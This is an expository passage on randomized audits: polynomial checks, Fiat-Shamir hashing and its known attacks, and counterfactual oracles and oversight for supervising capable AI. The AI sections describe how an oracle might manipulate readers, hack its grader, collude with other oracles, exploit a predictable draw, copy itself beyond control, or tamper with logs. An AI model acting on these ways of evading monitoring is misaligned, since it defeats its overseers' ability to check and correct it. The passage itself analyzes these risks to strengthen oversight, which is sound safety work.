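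Suppose q = 101 and the correct polynomial is x² + 3x + 5. A false polynomial of degree 2 passes a test at a random point with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. But if the prover knows that the verifier will test x = 20, it can add x − 20, which is zero there, to the correct polynomial and send x² + 4x − 15. Both polynomials equal 465 at x = 20, which leaves a remainder of 61 when divided by 101, so the false one passes. A test at x = 21 would catch it, because the correct polynomial leaves a remainder of 4 and the false one leaves 5.

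In a field with 2^128 elements, a false polynomial of degree one million passes a random check with probability less than 1 in 10^32. Changing one step of a calculation changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere, so one random check can expose a single wrong step in a huge calculation. A 5% audit of the steps would miss that error 95% of the time. The check covers only the calculation, so a factory could use this kind of proof to show that it added up its emissions correctly, but not that it measured them honestly.

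### Challenges computed from the prover's own message

Live challenges are inconvenient because the verifier has to be present while the prover works. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested that the prover compute the challenge itself by hashing its own messages. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that the method is essential in electronic voting because voters have to prove that their encrypted ballots are well formed, and no official can send each of them a live challenge. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the method as standard in systems that prove a machine-learning model ran correctly.

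The prover still commits before it learns the challenge, but it now learns the challenge in private and can start again if the challenge is unfavorable. It can also cheat if the hash leaves something out. For example, if the hash covers the commitment but not the claim being proved, the prover can see the challenge and then choose a claim to suit it. *VRMaaS* (2026) prevents this by hashing the full public statement and every earlier message before each challenge. If the κ-bit hash behaves like a random function, the extra chance of cheating after Q attempts is at most Q/2^κ according to the paper, which is negligible for a 256-bit hash.

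Retries are far more dangerous in an audit, because each one has a good chance of success. Suppose a factory hashes its own annual record to determine which 5% of entries the inspector will check. If the record contains 20 violations, the sample misses all of them 36% of the time. The factory can change a harmless detail, such as a comment, and hash the record again until the sample misses every violation, which takes about three attempts. With 400 violations, it would need about 800 million attempts, but a fast computer can make those in minutes. The inspector should add fresh randomness after receiving the record.

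In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found an attack that does not rely on lucky retries. They studied GKR, an interactive proof that a circuit (a calculation laid out as simple steps) produced its stated output. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for every hash function used in this way they can construct a circuit for which the proof accepts a false statement. Roughly, the circuit computes the hash itself, so a cheating prover can make the false output fit the coming challenge. This is the same polynomial trick as before, except that the prover calculates the test point instead of being told it.

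In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to break real systems. Researchers have published dozens of papers on such failures since 1986, and he considers the new examples only slightly less contrived than the old ones. His view is reasonable when someone trustworthy chose the calculation, but it is less reassuring when the program was written by a far more capable inspectee, which might hide the attack in a program that looks natural. The machine-checked proof of GKR's security in the 2026 paper covers only random challenges from a live verifier. An inspector that can wait for a dice roll or a beacon pulse does not need to take the risk of using Fiat-Shamir.

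### Checking an AI's answers at random

AI safety researchers have proposed late draws as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle might still be dangerous, because it could choose answers for their effect on its readers, for instance to persuade someone to release it.

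A counterfactual oracle is meant to have no reason to influence the people who read its answers. After the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody reads the answer and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how accurate it turned out to be. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. For example, if the oracle predicts that a quantity F will be o, a suitable reward after an erasure is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. Since the oracle earns this reward only when nobody has seen the answer, it gains nothing by influencing readers.

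Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction influenced investors and customers, so the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company was going to earn 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong because they estimated what profits would be if nobody read them. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that figure would have made the profit 10.5.

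Paul Christiano's related proposal, counterfactual oversight, uses human judgement. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a machine that makes many decisions consults a person about each one with a tiny probability, such as 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. At a million decisions a day, people would judge only about ten. They could take their time because their verdict may come long after the decision.

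*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that both proposals train the system on a random selection of its real cases. As long as the system cannot predict the selection, the checked cases are a fair sample, so it can't behave well only when someone is checking. But sampling this sparse helps mainly against frequent faults. At a rate of 0.001%, a single disastrous decision would almost certainly go unreviewed, and a system would have to make about 300,000 bad decisions before there was a 95% chance that a person had reviewed one.

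Critics have raised several other problems:

- The automatic grader is a physical machine, and a capable oracle might hack it. One commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* compared securing it to confining the AI in the first place. The reply was that a program that only measures the distance between two numbers is a much smaller target than a human reader.
- The oracle must care only about the current question. If it also wants later copies of itself to do well, it may try to manipulate readers after all. Armstrong's answer, in the discussion of his *Oracle paper*, was that designers can define the reward so that it ends with each question. But training a system on such a reward does not guarantee that it will want nothing else.
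- Several oracles can undermine one another. If their owners make separate draws, people may read one oracle's answer while another's is erased, and each could learn to help the other's manipulative predictions come true. A shared draw would erase all the answers together. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure.
- Rare checks make learning slow. A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* added that constant zero rewards might teach the system the wrong lesson, to which another replied that it could simply skip learning from unchecked answers.

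Another critic in that discussion thought such schemes rely on "winning a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the grader and the training, but the draw doesn't require such cleverness. It does have to be unpredictable, because an oracle that could predict it could answer accurately before every erasure and write anything the rest of the time without losing any reward.

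### Harm that a later audit cannot reach

An audit drawn after the act can detect a violation only once it has happened. This is good enough for a false tax return, which the tax office can correct, but not for the release of a dangerous virus.

Punishment may also come too late. By the time inspectors have proof, it may be impossible to punish a government that broke a treaty to win a war, or an AI system that has copied itself to computers its developer does not control. Let s be the chance that the inspector can still impose the penalty once it finds the violation. If an unpunished inspectee keeps its gain, an uncertain penalty has the same effect as an audit that misses some violations, and the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from p* to p*/s. With the usual threshold of p* = 10%, even checking everything will not deter the inspectee if s is below 10%.

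The inspector can demand a deposit before the inspectee acts, so that it does not have to collect a penalty afterwards. This works only if the deposit is large enough compared with what the inspectee could gain, and no deposit is large enough to deter an inspectee that expects to seize control of a country.

Some systems can avoid the problem by making the draw after the inspected party commits to an action but before the action takes effect. In the Benaloh challenge, the draw comes after the machine has fixed the encrypted vote but before anyone counts it. A company could also require an AI system to submit each change to its software in final form, then draw which changes to review and install nothing until the reviewers have finished. The system can't tell which changes the company will review, and the company stops any bad change it finds before the change does harm. At an audit rate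 of 5%, though, 95% of bad changes still get through. If a single bad change could be catastrophic, the company has to review every change.

Commitments stop the inspectee from changing its record later, but the record can still be false. Auditors need to compare it with something the inspectee could not forge, such as a bank's own copy of a statement or paper ballots that voters have checked. If auditors recognise only one in ten of the false entries they inspect, auditing 5% of entries is no better than a perfect audit of 0.5%, and the inspectee could make about 600 false entries before its chance of getting caught reached 95%. The number would be larger for a more capable forger.

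The draw also cannot select anything the inspected party left off its list. If a factory makes 1,010 shipments and lists 1,000, the other ten have no chance of being audited. The inspector therefore needs its own count, which is why a ballot manifest should not rely on the voting machines' totals.

Announcing the draw creates a new opportunity to cheat, because the inspected party now knows which evidence will be checked. In Iraq, a day's notice was enough to empty a building of documents. The inspector should therefore take custody of the evidence, or at least copy or seal it, before drawing the sample.

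Some violations, such as a day's air pollution, leave no evidence to collect later. The EPA could get around this by collecting a filter every day, storing the filters under seal, and choosing at random later which ones to weigh. That would save laboratory work but not the daily trips to change filters. The same approach suits any activity that is easy to record but laborious to examine, including the work of AI systems, whose developers can log everything and review a random sample of the logs. The inspectee's best remaining option is to interfere with the recorder, so an unexplained gap in the record should count as a violation.
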